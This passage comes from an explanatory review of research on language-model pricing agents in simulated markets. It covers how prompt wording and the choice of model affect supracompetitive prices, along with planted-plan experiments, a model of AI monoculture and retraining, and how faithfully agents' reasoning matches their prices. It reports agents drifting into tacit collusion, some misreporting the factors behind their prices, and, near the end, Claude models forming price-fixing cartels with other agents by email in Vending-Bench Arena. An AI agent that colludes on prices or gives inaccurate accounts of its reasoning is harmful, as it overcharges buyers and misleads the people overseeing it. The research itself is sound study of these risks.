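The two experiments also used different models and different surrounding text, so the strength of the instruction may not fully explain the results. One way to check is to give several models an unambiguously short horizon, as Tran and Yu (2026) did in the same market in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. In their normal prompt, they tell the agent to maximize total profit over all periods. In the short-sighted version, they tell it to maximize profit in the current period and add: "Profit in future periods does not count toward your goal."

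If definite wording were enough, prices should have dropped to the competitive level on every model. They did not. Over 40 sessions of 100 rounds, the collusion index based on prices barely fell for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and fell somewhat more for Microsoft's Phi-4:

| Model | Index with the long-run goal | Index with the current-round goal | Approximate prices |
|---|---|---|---|
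| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.91 and 1.88 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.86 and 1.74 |

An agent maximizing only its current-round profit would have undercut these prices. Cutting its price from 1.88 to about 1.64 would have raised that profit by around 17 percent.

This is probably because these agents' high prices had little to do with the future. Tran and Yu also multiplied all money amounts by ten, which changes nothing for a firm that compares profits. The index still shifted for six of the seven open-model setups they tested, which suggests that the agents were relying on the particular numbers they saw. An agent that charges 1.90 because the figure looks reasonable is colluding only in the broad sense, and telling it to ignore the future gives it no reason to lower its price, because fear of retaliation wasn't keeping the price high.

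With GPT-5.2, by contrast, the horizon wording changed how a firm responded to a rival's price cut, the reaction that in theory sustains high prices. Tran and Yu gave the model the P1 wording and the note-keeping setup of Fish and colleagues. They copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10 percent for a round, and compared the rival's next price in the copy and the original. With the long-run goal, the rival matched the cut in full, whereas a firm interested only in current profit would have followed about 37 percent of the way. With the current-round goal, the rival no longer matched the cut. The evidence is thin, since the test of the current-round goal at high prices consists of four forced cuts in one session.

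So the model clearly matters, even when the instruction makes the horizon as definite as possible. There is less support for a general rule that mentioning the future backfires. Tran and Yu's short-sighted instruction explicitly mentions future profit, and a discount factor of 0 also refers to it, but neither raised prices on the models with reported results. GPT-4 may still be an exception, because the increase in price-war talk under P3 was measured in its notes and nobody has repeated that count with a definite short horizon.

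It is still unclear whether the weak wording or the model itself explains GPT-4's result, because none of these experiments gave one model both a vague preference for early profit and a flat instruction to ignore later rounds. Running P2 on GPT-4 with Tran and Yu's sentence in place of the long-run goal would help distinguish the two explanations. If the price fell well below 1.69, P3 was too mild, but if it stayed near 1.69, GPT-4's prices probably never depended on the horizon it was given.

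## Why a sentence changes the price

A sentence in the instructions could change a price in at least three ways. It might add information the model lacked, such as the statement in P2 that a lower price wins customers. It might draw attention to one of several strategies the model had already learned. Or it might trigger a habit from training, so that an agent told to protect profitability sets prices as a cautious business adviser would.

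Missing knowledge is the weakest explanation, because P1 agents answered correctly every time Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting sells more. A difference in attention could explain why P1 and P2 lead to different prices, and habit could explain why prices stay above the competitive level under both. If attention matters, the agents' written plans should differ between the two wordings, and editing a plan by hand should change the price.

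### What the agents wrote

Fish and colleagues looked for such differences in the plans each agent writes for its next round. Asking the model to describe its strategy would have been simpler, but Manning, Zhu and Horton had shown in 2024 that language models describe their own strategies unreliably.

The 42 runs of the main experiment produced 88,419 sentences of plans, 49 percent of them under P1. Only 239 contained "price war" or "pricing war", and 59.8 percent of those came from P1. An agent might mention a price war because it intends to start one, so the researchers also sorted these sentences by meaning. They used an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each list with two averages, one for four sentences such as "We should avoid a price war" and one for four sentences in favor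 of starting one. The lists for 221 sentences were closer to the average for avoiding a price war, and 60.4 percent of these sentences came from P1. The researchers checked the method on 14 sentences, and it sorted all of them correctly, but eight of the 14 were the sentences used to calculate the averages.

The two groups of agents had nearly the same attitude to price wars. About 93 percent of the price-war sentences under P1 and about 91 percent under P2 were closer to avoidance. But P1 agents brought up the subject roughly one and a half times as often, which is consistent with a difference in attention.

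However, fewer than one plan in 100 mentions a price war. With two agents and 300 rounds per run, the experiment produced 25,200 plans but only 239 sentences about price wars, and some of those may be repeats because agents were told to carry important notes forward. If concern about price wars keeps prices high round after round, the plans usually don't name it.

Fish and colleagues therefore sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 clusters of similar meaning and had another model, GPT-4o, label each cluster in about four words. The cluster most typical of P1 is labeled "Maintain pricing within profitable range", and the one most typical of P2 "Continue undercutting competitor's price". Overall, P1 plans were more often about holding a price or reacting to the competitor, and P2 plans about exploring and undercutting. Both additions in P2, the invitation to take risks and the reminder about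 low prices, reappear in the plans, so the clusters can't show which one lowered prices.

Some clusters also reflect things other than strategy. Two are about keeping the price within a certain range and seem to differ mainly in currency scale. The most typical examples in one mention prices of about 2 to 5 dollars, and those in the other mention prices of about 14 to 23 dollars. P1's second most typical cluster is about reducing production costs, which the agents could not do.

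### Planting a thought

Even a clear difference in plans would not prove that the plans affect prices, because the instructions could influence plans and prices separately. Written reasons can also be misleading. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied nine newer models and found that the most collusive one reported its cooperative intent accurately but misreported which factors moved its prices.

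It is hard to determine whether human managers' opinions about pricing affect the prices they set. Han, Huffman and Liu found in 2024 that managers with lower cognitive skills favored undercutting and also set lower prices, but they could not tell whether the opinion caused the prices or whether cognitive skill explained both. With a simulation, researchers can rewind and change one thing. Fish and colleagues call their version of this method "implantation."

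To test how a sentence changes the price, the researchers return to the moment before round 7 of a finished run. They keep the instructions and the record of prices and sales but replace the agent's plan with a single sentence, such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". They also erase the agent's other notes, called insights, which might contradict the new plan. The model then sets a price, which the researchers compare with the round 7 price in the original run.

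They did this with each of three sentences about avoiding price wars, for both agents in rounds 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, which gave 3,024 new prices. They then inserted each of four sentences about undercutting in the same places, which gave another 4,032 prices. The table shows the average change in price, and its last row shows the difference between the two kinds of plan.

| Planted plan | All runs | P1 runs | P2 runs |
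|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Distance between the two | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

Fish and colleagues put each overall effect at about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, though the exact figure is closer to 4 percent. The markup is the amount by which the monopoly price exceeds cost, which is 0.925. Both effects are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

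The results are more informative when split by wording. Warnings about price wars raised prices almost three times as much under P2 as under P1, while undercutting plans lowered prices twice as much under P1 as under P2. Fish and colleagues conclude that P1 agents already had a "predisposition" to avoid price wars, so a warning changed little, and that P2 agents were already inclined to undercut. The last row of the table fits this conclusion. The choice of planted sentence mattered about equally under both wordings, but the original P1 prices were about 70 percent of the way from the undercutting result to the price-war result, and the original P2 prices about 30 percent.

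Erasing the notes may itself have changed prices. It cannot explain the 0.077 difference between the experiments, because both erased the same notes and differed only in the planted sentences, but it makes the separate effect of each kind of sentence less certain. If erasing the notes alone raised prices by 0.02, the warnings would account for only 0.019 of the increase, and the undercutting plans would have lowered prices by 0.058. Erasing the notes could also explain the split by wording. The deleted notes may have supported high prices under P1 and low prices under P2, so deleting them would bring the two groups closer together whatever the new sentence was. In that case, the wording would affect prices partly through notes that build up over the rounds, not only through a constant inclination. Planting a neutral sentence would help separate these possibilities.

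Each of the three warnings also directly advises the agent to avoid either drastic price cuts or constant undercutting, so the higher prices may show only that agents follow their plans. One could test whether the rival's expected reaction matters by planting the same advice with a different reason, for example that customers distrust sudden discounts.

The effects are also small compared with the difference between the two wordings. If P1 agents charged the monopoly price of 1.925 on average, their prices would be about 0.24 above the P2 average of 1.689. The planted warnings raised prices by about a sixth of that. On DeepSeek-V3.1, where Garra found a gap of 0.33, an effect of the same size would be about an eighth of the gap. However, a planted sentence acts for only one round, while the instructions are there in every round.

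### Do agents punish price cuts?

Concern about a price war makes sense only if the rival would respond to a price cut. Fish and colleagues looked for such responses in the prices from the main experiment, using the regression

$$p_t = a + \gamma\,p_{t-1} + \delta\,p^{\text{rival}}_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *γ* measures how closely an agent stays to its own last price, *δ* measures how much it follows its rival's last price, and *ε* is the error term. This *δ* is not the discount factor. The constant *a* differs for every firm in every run, so the regression compares each agent only with itself. The data come from rounds 101 to 300, when every agent could see a full 100 rounds of history.

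| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price (*γ*) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Rival's last price (*δ*) | 0.103 | 0.022 |
| Share of price variation explained | 21% | 8% |

When a rival lowered its price by 10 cents, a P1 agent's next price was about 1 cent lower on average, and a P2 agent's was about 0.2 cents lower. The P2 figure is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. In Garra's rerun on DeepSeek-V3.1, however, the response was larger under P2. Fish and colleagues consider the pattern they found consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over several rounds and are stronger under P1.

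The regression also gives a rough estimate of a planted warning's effect if it stayed in place. Agents stay close to their last prices and follow each other a little, so an upward push of 0.039 in every round would build up to about 0.06 with the P2 figures and 0.09 with the P1 figures. That would be between a quarter and two fifths of a gap of 0.24, so concern about price wars could be an important part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

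The regression is weak evidence that P1 agents punish price cuts. A firm that cares only about its profit in the current round, and has no intention of punishing anyone, would still match roughly 40 percent of a rival's cut. P1 agents matched only 10 percent in the next round, and about 20 percent if the rival's price stayed low.

Reactions of this size would not deter price cuts either. Suppose two P1 agents charge 1.925, and one drops its price to 1.66 for one round and then returns to 1.925. It gains about 7.4 in that round. Its rival would lower its own price by less than 3 cents in the next round, and this reduction would shrink by about half each round after that. These reactions would cost the first agent about 2.6 in total, so even a perfectly patient agent would profit from the cut.

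The calculation assumes that agents respond to large cuts in the same proportion as to everyday price changes, which may be wrong. An effective threat would also rarely show up in the data, because nobody would test it. Forced price cuts are better evidence, and when Tran and Yu used them on GPT-5.2, the rival matched the cut in full.

Another sign that P1 agents take their rivals into account comes from 21 further runs in which Fish and colleagues gave P1 to one firm and P2 to the other. The P1 agent charged less than it would have against another P1 agent, so P1 does not simply make an agent settle on a high price. The P1 agent still charged more than its P2 rival and earned less.

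### Collusion or poor optimization

Some P1 agents charged more than the monopoly price, which neither a selfish firm nor a perfect cartel would do. These agents may simply have been bad at finding the most profitable price. For example, in round 126 of one run, a P1 agent planned to keep its price at 2.32 to 2.33 and wrote, "This is where the profit maximizes."

That was wrong whatever its rival charged. Even if the rival charged so much that it sold nothing, the agent's best price for a single round would be about 1.80. A price between 1.80 and 1.925 can make sense if the agent expects its rival to respond to a cut, but at 2.32 both firms would benefit from charging less. If both charged 2.32, each would earn 23.6 per round, barely more than the 22.3 they would earn under competition. An agent that cut its price by only ten cents would earn 29.9 in that round.

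GPT-4 had found the best price in every run without a rival in which it could keep its notes, so it had the basic skill. Two firms make the task harder, because an agent's sales also change when its rival changes its price. Cooper and colleagues showed in 2015 that sellers who ignore competition when they estimate demand can end up with prices anywhere from competitive to collusive, depending on where they start. Abada and Lambin proposed in 2023 that high prices among Q-learning programs may come from too little exploration rather than from punishment. Something similar could happen under P1, which warns the agent against actions that undermine profitability. An agent that takes this warning as a reason not to experiment may never find out that a lower price would earn more.

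Buyers pay too much in either case, but the two explanations predict different things about better models. If high prices are mistakes, they should fall as models improve. The consultancy Keystone reports evidence that they do. Two agents using OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached the competitive price within 500 to 700 rounds, while agents using the older GPT-4o took longer and sometimes had not settled there after 3,000. But when Fish and colleagues ran P1 on the much newer GPT-5.2, the average price was still 1.79. Average profit was 27.2, below the roughly 32.5 that each firm would earn if both charged 1.79 in every round. The agents kept prices high but did not coordinate well enough to earn the full profit from those prices.

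Poor optimization and restraint towards the rival can also reinforce each other. An agent that avoids price cuts because it is concerned about a price war never tries the cut that would show its mistake. For GPT-4, there is reasonable evidence that plans about price wars raise prices, but much less evidence that the agents punish cuts strongly enough to make high prices worth keeping. The results therefore meet the broad definition of algorithmic collusion but only partly support the strict one.

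### A shared leaning towards high prices

High prices can also arise without any punishment if competing firms take advice from the same model. Cao and Hu (2026) work this out mathematically in *LLM Collusion*. Later versions of the paper are titled *Collusive Pricing Under LLM* and *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*.

In their market, two sellers can each charge a high or a low price. Profits depend on a number *r* between 1 and 2, and with *r* = 1.5 they are:

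| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges the high price | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges the low price | 3.5 | 2 |

A seller earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does, but both sellers are better off if both charge the high price. They ask the same language model for a price in every round and follow its recommendation. The model is in a high-price mode with probability *θ*, its built-in leaning, and otherwise in a low-price mode. Each seller's recommendation matches the mode with probability *ρ*, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. Firms that want consistent results often reduce the randomness of the model's answers, which raises *ρ*.

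From time to time, the developer retrains the model on the sellers' results. It increases *θ* if high-price recommendations earned more on average than low-price ones, and reduces it if they earned less. With *h* for the overall share of high-price recommendations, the difference in average profit is

$$\Delta = 2(r-1) - \frac{r\,\rho(1-\rho)}{h(1-h)}$$

Suppose the model has no leaning (*θ* = 0.5) and *ρ* is 0.85. A seller with a high-price recommendation then has a rival with the same recommendation about 75 percent of the time. High-price recommendations earn 2.62 on average and low-price ones 2.38, so retraining strengthens the leaning towards high prices. If *ρ* is only 0.7, the recommendations differ more often, the averages are 2.37 and 2.63, and retraining moves the model towards low prices. High prices can last only if *ρ* exceeds

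$$\rho_c = \frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

which is about 0.789 for *r* = 1.5.

Above this threshold, the result depends on where the model starts. With *ρ* at 0.85, a model whose *θ* starts below 0.154 moves towards low prices, and one that starts higher moves towards *θ* = 0.846, where about three quarters of recommendations are for the high price. Chance also matters when the developer retrains on little data. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations from *θ* = 0.5 for each of several batch sizes. Prices ended high in 15 percent of the simulations when the developer retrained after every round, in 70 percent when it retrained every four rounds, and in all of them when it retrained every 64. Developers usually release major updates only every 6 to 12 months, so Cao and Hu expect real batches to be large.

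The mechanism depends on the strong assumption that both sellers' recommendations in a round come from the same mode. If the model drew a mode separately for each request, a high-price recommendation would give a seller no information about its rival's recommendation, and the low price would always earn more. Real agents might share a mode when their prompts and market records are similar, but using the same model is not enough. The mechanism also requires retraining to reward profit. Developers do collect user data, but the feedback training that Fish and colleagues describe rewards answers that people find satisfactory, which may have little to do with a seller's profit.

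Retraining also can't explain the experiments with GPT-4, because the model stayed the same throughout each run and OpenAI excluded the agents' prompts from training. The sellers in Cao and Hu's analysis also give the model no price history, so it can't punish a price cut. Their result is useful mainly as a warning that a small initial leaning could grow over successive versions of a model. Wording doesn't appear in the equations, but if a phrase shifted the leaning from just below 0.154 to just above it, retraining could eventually produce a very different market.

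Cao and Hu also conclude that a market with several AI providers should be more competitive, because the firms' recommendations would match less often. Experiments do not clearly support this. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) paired agents built on different models and found that this variety does not by itself reduce collusion.

### Where the leaning might come from

There is some evidence that models lean toward cooperation in business settings before any retraining on market results. Cao and Hu report that Robinson and Burden found in 2025 that language models cooperated in nearly 98 percent of cases when a strategic game was presented as a real business situation, but in 37 percent when the same rules described an imaginary world. The business setting added no information about the payoffs, so it probably activated something the models had learned in training.

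One possible source is the models' training text. Business books and case studies often explain why competitors do better when they avoid price cuts. In the GPT-4 experiment, one agent wrote in its plan that a price war "could eventually erode profits". An agent that Keppo and colleagues built on another developer's model wrote that price wars "could erode profit margins". The similar wording suggests a common source, but developers also train models on other models' output, which could spread the same habit.

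Human feedback is another possible cause. The people who rate a model's answers may prefer cautious commercial advice, which would train the model to give more of it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* found large differences in strategic behavior between models of similar ability, which shared business texts alone would not easily explain. Testing the same model before and after feedback training would show whether that stage raises prices, but researchers running these market experiments usually have access only to the finished model.

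Fish and colleagues leave the question open because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's behavior to particular documents in its training data. They suggest that publications about antitrust, including court cases and their own paper, may contribute to the problem by describing how firms keep prices high. If so, every new case against algorithmic collusion would give later models more material to learn collusion from.

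## Whether the words or the model decide

The gap between P1 and P2 was measured on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that few firms would choose for pricing today. If the two texts cause the gap, it should reappear on other models, but if it depends on how GPT-4 responds to them, a different model could shrink or reverse it. Researchers have since tested similar pairs of wordings on newer models and compared different models on the same wording.

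### The original texts on DeepSeek-V3.1

In the closest replication, from September 2026, Garra kept the prompts, the market, the agents' notes and the 21 runs per wording. Garra replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, because GPT-4 was too expensive. The predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, had failed the preliminary test with a single seller.

P1 agents again charged more than P2 agents. If the wording made no difference, the probability of a price gap this large would be 0.00006, and the probability of a total profit gap this large would be 0.00005. Prices were lower than with GPT-4, however. Under P1, 16 of the 21 runs ended above the competitive price, and only one ended above the monopoly price. Under P2, only 6 runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

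Garra gives exact average prices for a third of these runs, seven per wording, which all used the smallest currency scale. The scale itself made no significant difference. With the GPT-4 results and a later run on GPT-5.2, the averages are:

| Model | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Close to 1.925, in some runs above it | 1.689 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.730 | 1.398 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.79 | Not tested |

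Changing the wording on DeepSeek moved the price by 0.33. Changing the model from GPT-4 to DeepSeek while keeping P2 moved it by 0.29, so in this comparison the words and the model mattered about equally.

On GPT-4, both groups charged more than the competitive price, and the wording affected only how much more. On DeepSeek, however, the P1 market met the broad definition of algorithmic collusion, while the P2 market, on average, did not. A firm could therefore change whether it meets that definition by replacing two sentences with one.

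P2 agents on DeepSeek set prices lower than competition required, which reduced their profits. If both firms charge 1.398, each earns about 19.0 per round, 15 percent less than at the competitive price, and makes less than one extra sale. Neither agent could easily have noticed the mistake, because raising its own price to the best reply, about 1.44, would have increased its profit by only 1 percent. A possible reason for the low prices is that the agents were trying to test prices and maintain sales volume, the topics most typical of P2 agents' plans.

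### Faster reactions and lower prices

Garra also repeated the regression of an agent's price on both firms' last prices. On DeepSeek, agents responded more strongly to the rival under P2, the reverse of the GPT-4 result:

| Rounds | Wording | Own last price | Rival's last price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 150 | P1 | 0.610 | 0.329 |
| 2 to 150 | P2 | 0.269 | 0.526 |
| 101 to 300 | P1 | 0.919 | 0.077 |
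| 101 to 300 | P2 | 0.829 | 0.165 |

In the early rounds, a P2 agent answered a 10-cent price cut by lowering its own price about 5 cents in the next round, while a P1 agent lowered its price about 3 cents. Later responses were smaller because prices had mostly settled by round 150.

The later figures may make the agents look less responsive than they were. An agent that stays close to its own last price reacts slowly, but its reactions add up. If one agent cut its price by 10 cents and kept it there, the regression for rounds 101 to 300 implies that the other would eventually cut its price by 9 to 10 cents under either wording. It would get halfway in about four rounds under P2 and about eight under P1. These projections are rough, especially for P1, because small errors in the first coefficient change them a lot. But they are consistent with the two firms' average prices in a DeepSeek run,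 which were usually close together, whether high or low.

This doesn't fit well with an explanation based on punishment. A quick response deters price cuts better than a slow one, so if the expected response kept prices high, P2 markets should have had higher prices. On DeepSeek, the firms seem to have followed each other toward whatever price level the market was heading for, and the wording influenced that level.

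The agents' notes differ from GPT-4's in a similar way. Garra found 1,610 sentences about price wars and sorted them by meaning, as Fish and colleagues had done. P1 produced 53 percent of all the sentences, but 73.5 percent of those closer to avoiding a price war. P2 produced 69.7 percent of those closer to starting one. By these figures, about 74 percent of P1's sentences leaned towards avoidance, compared with 30 percent of P2's. With GPT-4, the two shares were almost equal.

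On GPT-4 the wording changed how often agents wrote about price wars, and on DeepSeek it changed their attitude to them. Garra warns that the second category is broad and includes sentences that only prepare for a price war or describe an aggressive response. There was also no money for implantation on DeepSeek, so nobody knows whether these thoughts affected its prices. Still, the same two texts appear to have produced a price gap in the same direction on both models through different reasoning. On DeepSeek, the topic most typical of P1 was almost nine times as common under P1 as under P2. It included cooperative pricing and "mutual optimization", although P1 doesn't mention cooperation.

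### What the GPT-5.2 run leaves open

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reported a collusion index for GPT-5.2 of 0.70 based on prices and 0.43 based on profits. High prices under P1 are therefore not limited to older models.

The researchers ran only P1, however, so the result doesn't show how P2's effect would differ. P2 might have produced 1.75 on this model, making the choice of wording nearly irrelevant, or 1.45, making it decisive. Tran and Yu's test with a current-round goal showed that GPT-5.2 does respond to its instructions, but that test changed the goal itself, a much larger change than switching from P1 to P2.

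### One added sentence on nine models

In the broadest test of wording so far, also from September 2026, Lee and Park tested nine models with two texts that are easier to compare than P1 and P2. Both instruct the agent to maximize its long-run cumulative profit and to think about how today's price affects the future. The second adds one sentence reminding the agent that "lowering your price may increase your sales volume" by attracting the competitor's customers, so any consistent difference must come from that sentence.

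In other respects the agents had less information than those of Fish and colleagues. Each round, an agent saw only the last round's prices and its own cumulative profit. It kept no notes, and the published prompt does not state what a unit costs to make. Runs lasted 300 rounds and started from a random price. Lee and Park tested every model in a two-firm market and all but one in a three-firm market.

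They scored the runs with the profit version of the collusion index. Their two-firm benchmarks are too low. They correspond to profits per firm of 18.3 at the competitive price and 31.6 at the monopoly price, but the demand formula gives 22.3 and 33.75. As a result, firms at the competitive price score 0.30 instead of 0, and firms at the monopoly price score 1.16 instead of 1. The highest score in the round-by-round data is also 1.16. The table below corrects the two-firm scores for five of the models. The three-firm benchmarks are close to the right values, so those scores are as published.

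| Model | Two firms, without the reminder | Two firms, with it | Three firms, without the reminder | Three firms, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.49 | −0.32 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.06 | −1.33 | −0.52 | −0.57 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.86 | −3.94 | −1.08 | −2.06 |

The first three are proprietary models, which users can reach only through their developers' services. After the correction, they are also the only models of the nine that earned more than the competitive profit in the two-firm market. The six open models all earned less, and Llama often sold below cost. This may be partly due to the prompt, since an agent that isn't told its costs can only infer them from its accumulated losses.

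For the three-firm market, Lee and Park report no significant effect of wording on any of the proprietary models, but significant effects on two small open ones, Llama-3.1 8B (p = 0.010) and Qwen-2.5 7B (p = 0.044). The numbers don't support the conclusion that wording matters only to weak models.

GPT-5 shows why. Its average score was 0.384 without the reminder and 0.157 with it, so the single sentence went with a drop of more than half. But each average comes from only three runs. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individual runs lie from their average, was 0.45 without the reminder and 0.07 with it. The uncertainty in the difference between the averages is therefore

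$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45^2}{3}+\frac{0.07^2}{3}} \approx 0.26$$

With so few runs, a difference has to be about four times its uncertainty to be significant at the usual threshold. The sentence would therefore have had to lower GPT-5's score by about 1.1, more than the entire distance between monopoly and competition. The test would have missed an effect large enough to matter to every buyer in the market.

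Neither of the significant results for the small models would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight models at once. Both models also earned less than the competitive profit under either text, so the reminder changed how badly they priced rather than how much they colluded.

Looking at all the models together is more informative. In the two-firm market, all nine models scored lower with the reminder. If the sentence had no effect and the models were independent of each other, all nine scores would move in the same direction about once in 256 experiments. In the three-firm market, seven of eight models scored lower, the exception being Claude Haiku 4.5. This is decent evidence that a reminder about undercutting lowers profits on most models. It also helps with a question that P1 and P2 left open, because here the reminder comes without an invitation to take risks.

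The size of the effect varied widely, even between two models from the same developer and generation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, profit in the median round was close to the monopoly level with or without the reminder. For Claude Haiku 4.5, profit in the median two-firm round was about 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level without the reminder, and below the competitive level with it.

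The model accounts for roughly 84 percent of the variation among the 18 two-firm averages (nine models with two texts each), and the wording for just under 10 percent. The rest comes from chance and from some models reacting to the wording more than others. The model's share is so high partly because the set includes models that lose money on every sale, which no firm would keep using. Among the three proprietary models, the model accounts for 59 percent and the wording for 27 percent, a large share for one true and rather obvious sentence.

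### Reasoning that matches conduct

Lee and Park mainly studied whether anyone could detect collusion by reading an agent's reasoning. They classified the reasoning from each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral by its vocabulary. They sorted prices into the same categories by whether the agent charged less than, more than or about the same as its rival's last price. Then they compared the shares of the three categories between the reasoning and the prices, using a measure that is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

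The most collusive models wrote fairly openly about what they were doing. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about cooperating, they generally priced that way, and the measure was 0.03 for Haiku and 0.10 for Sonnet. It was 0.23 for GPT-5 and between 0.23 and 0.46 for the open models, whose reasoning contained no cooperative language.

The measure is lenient because it compares totals for a whole run. An agent that wrote about cooperation in the first half and practiced it only in the second could still score 0. An agent can also describe its intentions accurately but be wrong about its reasons. Lee and Park checked whether the factors a model named were the ones its prices followed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a comparatively poor 0.68 out of 1, while GPT-5 scored 0.94. Lee and Park found no reliable link between this kind of accuracy and collusion among the nine models.

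### One text, four models

*Who Leads and Who Collects*, published in October 2026, keeps the wording fixed. Its author, Jun Yeong Lee, gave one shortened version of P1 to the cheapest current models from four developers, with reasoning set to the minimum. The agents had to maximize long-run profit and saw the unit cost, the allowed price range, the last 20 rounds, and two short notes of their own. Four firms shared each market, so the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each.

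These are the results when all four firms used the same model:

| Model | Average opening price | Average final price | Collusion index (profit) | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

Opening prices are averages over all markets in which the model took part, including mixed ones.

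With identical instructions, the index ranged across models from well below competitive profit to nearly 80 percent of the way to monopoly profit. GPT-5 nano's score was negative because its prices were often too high, not because it competed. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where so many buyers gave up that the firms earned little. Its agents mostly followed a rule to stay near their rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever firm had last changed its own.

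The opening prices may explain much of the later pricing. An agent chooses its first price before it has seen any sales, so only the instructions and the model can influence it. Gemini agents opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude agents at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models nearly stopped changing them and the market stayed where it was. From then on, Gemini responded to a rival's new undercut by lowering its own price only 22 percent of the time, and Claude 18 percent. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, prices never fell. The firms stayed at 3.00 and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although they were earning less than half the competitive profit.

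Those opening prices may have come from the instructions, which give a unit cost of 1.00 and an allowed range of 0.00 to 5.00. The midpoint between cost and ceiling is 3.00, and the midpoint of the whole range is 2.50. Nobody has tested whether a ceiling of 4.00 would lower the first price and, as a result, the last one. If it did, a technical limit that a manager fills in without thinking about competition would be the most influential part of the prompt.

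Jun Yeong Lee concludes that collusion "is a property of the model". Lee and Park's results make this hard to accept without qualification, because Claude Haiku 4.5 scored very differently in the two studies. It scored 0.79 with four firms and the shortened P1, but 0.02 with three firms and Lee and Park's text without the reminder, even though fewer firms should make collusion easier. Three runs are too few to rely on the exact figure. Lee and Park's agents also had no notes or cost information, and they started from a random price instead of Haiku's habitual 2.50. Both texts asked for long-run profit, so the rest of the setup probably mattered a great deal.

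In mixed markets, the outcome also depends on which model a deployer's rivals use, which the deployer cannot control. A market with two Gemini firms and two DeepSeek firms reached an index of 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 for the all-Gemini and all-DeepSeek markets. The DeepSeek firms scored 0.87 there, up from 0.24 among themselves, although neither their instructions nor their model had changed. The Gemini firms established a high price, charging 1.85 on average, and rarely responded when the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79, so the DeepSeek firms collected more of the gain.

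Other mixtures had the opposite effect. Claude and DeepSeek together reached 0.33, below their average of 0.52, and a market with one firm of each model reached only 0.02, below the four-model average of 0.40. The fully mixed market's result is the most reliable of these. None of the others is significant on its own after accounting for all seven mixed markets, so they rest on a pattern across several combinations.

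The agents' notes complicate Lee and Park's finding that collusive models are open about colluding. Words such as "cooperate" and "coordinate" appeared in about half of the Gemini and Claude agents' notes but in only 0.5 percent of GPT-5 nano's. A reader looking for signs of collusion would therefore find almost none in the notes of GPT-5 nano, which charged the highest prices.

### Vending machines that can email each other

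In the experiments described so far, agents could communicate only through prices. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, has run a series of tests that also let agents use email, which makes explicit collusion possible. Its *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it by its final bank balance. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send payments.

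Customers in the Arena nearly always buy the cheapest product, so undercutting a rival by a cent can take almost all of its sales. The pressure to cut prices is much stronger than in the logit market, and so is the temptation to agree on a minimum price.

The agents' instructions do not mention price agreements. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of what Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports about the company's tests, quotes their opening, "You are competing against other agents", and their warning that only the most profitable will remain in operation after the year. The test's general instructions also tell the agents to do whatever it takes to reach the highest possible balance.

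This wording is not innocuous in the sense used here, because an ordinary manager would hardly threaten a pricing tool with shutdown, and "whatever it takes" could easily sound like permission to break rules. This is so even though the wording doesn't mention coordination and its effect on prices is as hard to predict as that of "only the most profitable agent survives". The Arena is therefore poor evidence about harmless phrases. It is more useful for comparing models, because successive models have faced much the same task and behaved very differently.

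Anthropic's Claude models have the longest record:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Formed a cartel in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | By May | Formed cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May and June | Less often than those models; 4 of 12 runs in other simulations |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 9 of 12 runs in other simulations; started every cartel in five Arena runs |
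| Claude Opus 5 | July | Joined an agreement on a minimum price |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | None in four Arena games |

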